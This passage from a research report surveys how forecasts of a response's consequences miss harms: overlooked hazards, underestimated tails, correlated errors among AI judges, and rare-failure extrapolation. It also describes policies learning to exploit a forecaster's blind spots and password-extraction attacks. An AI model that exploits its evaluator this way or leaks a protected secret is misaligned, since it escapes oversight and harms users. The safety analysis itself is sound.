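Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OOD-MMSafe*, measured this kind of failure with 455 requests, each paired with an image. Each request sounds harmless, but acting on it would be dangerous in the setting shown. The researchers recorded how often a model's answer completely failed to recognize the hazard. They also tried requests that stated a malicious intention, and ordinary requests with a safety policy for the relevant category of harm.

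| Model | Ordinary request | Stated malicious intention | Ordinary request with safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.0% | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |

These figures are not typical failure rates, because the researchers selected cases that frontier models had failed. The models are also about a year old, and they were answering requests, not forecasting consequences. As the last column shows, the models recognized most of the hazards they had missed once a policy pointed them to the right category, so they had the necessary knowledge. Training can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model partly for reasoning as it would with the policy in its prompt, and its failure rate fell to 5.7%.

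A developer could therefore ask the forecaster about each category of harm separately, instead of asking only what will happen. With little effort, this should reveal many outcomes the forecaster would otherwise leave out, but only in categories that someone has thought to list.

### The upper tail of numerical forecasts

A forecaster may also predict the right quantity but give it the wrong range. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 28 language models predict the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of future values. The data came from a strategy game, simulated epidemics and several real-world series, including measles cases. Many of the series grew faster and faster and could then suddenly reverse.

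On these series, more capable models made better short-range forecasts but worse long-range ones. For measles, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. This reversal seems to require accelerating growth. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention, but +0.61 in a control with steady growth and a similar drop.

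The upper tail caused the problem. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth, while their 10th percentile stayed about where weaker models put it. When growth stopped, the actual value was far below the raised percentile. When forecasting Brazilian hyperinflation, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model can therefore mention a possibility in its reasoning without changing its forecast much.

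But the 90th percentiles were too low on average. In the strategy game, only 61% of long-range outcomes fell below them for quantities that could collapse. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% did. More capable models came closer to the correct 90%, but they lost accuracy because their occasional overestimates were enormous. Whether this makes them worse forecasters for a cautious reward depends on which error matters more. If the quantity is a harm, such as the number of infections, an upper tail that is too low understates the danger, while one that is far too high can make a good response look terrible.

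The error also changes what α means. A developer who uses these percentiles to find the worst 10% of outcomes in the strategy game would choose a cutoff that 39% of outcomes exceed.

Common tests can miss the problem. When Merrill and colleagues scored strategy-game forecasts only on whether a value would pass one threshold, more capable models did better (a correlation of +0.50), but they did worse when the same forecasts were scored on the whole distribution (−0.51). A developer should therefore test a forecaster on the whole range of outcomes, especially the harmful end. Even the whole-distribution tests stop at the 90th percentile, so they provide no direct evidence about harms that occur once in 1,000 cases.

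### Human and simulated experts

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They put the same questions to five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences can compound because the total risk is a product:

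risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage

If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the estimated total would be less than 3% of the correct value, even if the estimated probability of success were perfect.

As the experts considered more capable AI, the human experts' distribution of total risk became more heavy-tailed, with extreme losses further from the typical value. The simulated experts' distribution showed no such pattern. Nobody knows the true values, so the human experts may have been too worried, but it is reasonable to be more uncertain about unfamiliar technology. Murray and colleagues state that entirely new kinds of attack would require a different method, because their models start from known scenarios.

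Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and traced one low estimate to an ambiguous question. The background material gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A forecaster's apparent failure to consider large losses can therefore come from the wording of a question. But the panels still disagreed about the numbers of attackers and attempts.

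The experiment also suggests that forecasts vary more across models than across personas. Forecasts from different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A developer who uses disagreement as a sign of uncertainty should therefore use different models and record their estimates before any discussion.

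### When forecasters agree

Using different models helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

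Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. They estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, which were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

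Adding weaker judges can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time.

Because of the same problem, agreement among several forecasters that a response will do no harm is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a response has a serious hidden harm, and each forecaster would predict such a harm half of the time. If one forecaster predicts no serious harm, the chance that there is one falls to 5.3%. If a second forecaster agrees, the chance falls to 2.7% if the two forecasters' misses are independent, but only to 4.2% if their misses have a correlation of 0.56. Eisenstein and colleagues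 found that reward models with the same pretraining shared errors, and the newer results suggest that using forecasters from several developers only partly solves the problem. These studies measured wrong answers to fixed questions, though, and omitted consequences could be more or less correlated.

### Reserving probability for a disaster

Instead of trying to find every missing harm, a developer could assume that each forecast is incomplete and reserve a probability ε for a disaster that nobody predicted. If the disaster is worth −D and the predicted outcomes have mean m, the new mean is

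(1 − ε) · m − ε · D

If ε and D are the same for every response, the common term cancels and the difference between A and B becomes (1 − ε)(m_A − m_B). This has the same sign as m_A − m_B, so the ranking never changes. The entropic formula also preserves the ranking. For CVaR, the reserve affects rankings in the same way as a slightly smaller α. With ε = 0.01, for example, α effectively drops from 0.10 to 0.091. This can reverse a close comparison between predicted harms, but it cannot reveal a harm that is missing from A's forecast.

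The reserve does change how A and B compare with a refusal that is exempt from it. If D = 1,000, the unpredicted injury leaves A with a mean of 10, and refusal has a fixed score of 0, the results are:

| Reserved probability ε | A: full advice | B: partial advice | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.7% | 2.9 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 1.2% | −2.1 | −7.1 | 0 |

At a reserve of 0.7%, partial advice has fallen below refusal, but full advice, the response with the hidden injury, still ranks first. A larger reserve makes refusal the best response. If refusal had the same reserve as the other responses, the original ranking would not change.

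For the reserve to help choose between answers, ε must depend on the response. One option is to make it larger when there are fewer real cases of similar advice. Suppose developers have records of 50 people who followed advice like A and 10,000 who followed advice like B, with no serious harm in either group. The 95% upper bounds on the probability of such a harm are then 5.8% for A and 0.03% for B. If these bounds are the reserves and a harm is worth −100, A scores 3.6 and B scores 4.97, so B ranks higher even though the forecaster still leaves out the injury.

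This method depends on deciding which cases are similar. If none of the 50 people had the dangerous condition, their records provide little evidence about patients who have it. The method also penalizes good advice for being new, as other forms of pessimism do.

The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical tool, can provide another estimate from past outcomes. The estimated chance that the next case will have a new kind of outcome is roughly the share of past cases whose kind of outcome occurred only once. If 12 of 1,000 recorded cases had such outcomes, that chance is about 1.2%. Most new outcomes may be harmless, so the developer would still need to estimate what fraction are disasters.

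### Sets that admit new outcomes

A more flexible approach scores a response by its lowest mean across all distributions close to the forecast. If KL divergence from the forecast defines closeness, none of these distributions can give probability to an outcome the forecast leaves out. Wasserstein distance allows such outcomes. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the forecast form a Wasserstein ball.

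Suppose all of A's predicted futures end in recovery, and the distance from recovery to the injury is 1. With δ = 0.1, an adversary can move 10% of the probability to the injury, although the forecaster never predicted it. A's score then falls from 10 to −1.

The adversary can also lower B's score. Suppose partial advice could lead to a delayed diagnosis worth −100. If this outcome is also at a distance of 1 from B's predicted futures, B's score falls from 5 to −5.5 and full advice still scores higher. If the distance is 2, the adversary can move only 5% of the probability, so B scores −0.25 and beats full advice. The ranking depends on the distances, which the developer has to choose.

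A useful distance between outcomes would reflect how easily one could happen instead of the other. Judging that requires causal knowledge, which a forecaster with a blind spot may lack. If distance is instead the difference in value, each unit of probability moved from +10 to −100 moves a distance of 110. Every response's mean then falls by exactly δ, provided that values can go low enough, so the ranking never changes. Similarity of wording is also a poor measure, since "the patient took the drug and recovered" is very close to "the patient took the drug and died".

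A small ball also doesn't rule out rare disasters. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very close in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have arbitrarily different worst cases once the number of uses is large enough. For example, moving one-millionth of the probability to an injury at distance 1 uses only 0.000001 of the allowed distance, but would mean about 1,000 injuries over a billion answers.

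### Extrapolating from near misses

Observed near misses may show how bad the unseen cases could be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues developed the line-fitting method that Schwarzer and Niekum later studied. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model produces a specified harmful output, even when the output is too unlikely to appear in an ordinary test. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is.

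Suppose one request in 100 has a harmful-output probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line means assuming that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. One request in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability of at least 1.7%.

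The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models available in 2024. From tests with 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

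This method depends on unseen failures resembling the seen ones. Requests in the test and in later use must come from the same distribution, and the line must stay straight beyond the observed data. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

It also needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. In the medical example, A's simulated futures are all worth exactly 10, so the ten worst are identical and there is no trend to extend. Measuring the drug's blood concentration could show that some patients came close to an overdose. That measurement would not reveal an allergic reaction, which can happen at a normal concentration.

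In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, a test can easily miss a rare kind of input. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, but 891 prompts from later use would contain about three. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary attacks. Their remedy, training the model to have a more predictable tail, also helped with natural prompts that users had written. A version designed to change the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

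The training can even compensate for a test that differs from later use. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts came from the others, the error fell by a factor of 59. But the training needed examples from the later distribution, so the forecast still leaves out any kind of failure that is absent from all the training data.

Predictable failures are not necessarily rare. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard that normally blocks updates aimed at raising a risk score, and kept the same division between test and later prompts. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

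### How training widens the gap

A forecaster's omissions may matter little at first because the policy rarely gives the responses they affect. Training can make those responses common, because a reward that penalizes only predicted harms gives an advantage to risky responses whose harms the forecaster misses.

Suppose a policy initially gives full advice 49.5% of the time, partial advice 49.5% of the time, and a third response 1% of the time. The forecaster correctly predicts that full advice injures 3% of users. The third response is also risky, but the forecaster predicts no injuries and values it at 10. Training on the mean or on CVaR with α = 0.10 would have these results:

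| Reward and KL coefficient | Third response | Injuries if its true rate is 3% | Injuries if its true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, β = 10 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| CVaR, β = 10 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean, β = 1 | 32% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| CVaR, β = 1 | 75% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

With a strong KL penalty (β = 10), CVaR prevents most injuries because the policy moves mainly from full to partial advice. With a weak penalty (β = 1), the third response becomes dominant. If its true injury rate is 6%, CVaR causes more injuries than the mean reward does, while the forecaster predicts almost none. A policy can exploit the forecaster this way without understanding it, because training increases the probability of responses that score well.

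A lower rate of predicted harm after training may therefore mean that the policy has become safer, or that it has shifted to harms the forecaster misses. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against any risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety. Their own score was based only on the first token of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later. They checked 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained models. The original model had revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. The trained model revealed it in none, so in this case training had reduced the harm itself.

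That check was informative because training had not used it. A developer who trains a policy on predicted consequences could similarly reserve some forecasters for testing, but if their errors are correlated with those of the training forecasters, they may miss the same outcomes. Records of what happened to people who followed the new policy's advice avoid this problem, but they take time to collect, especially for rare harms.
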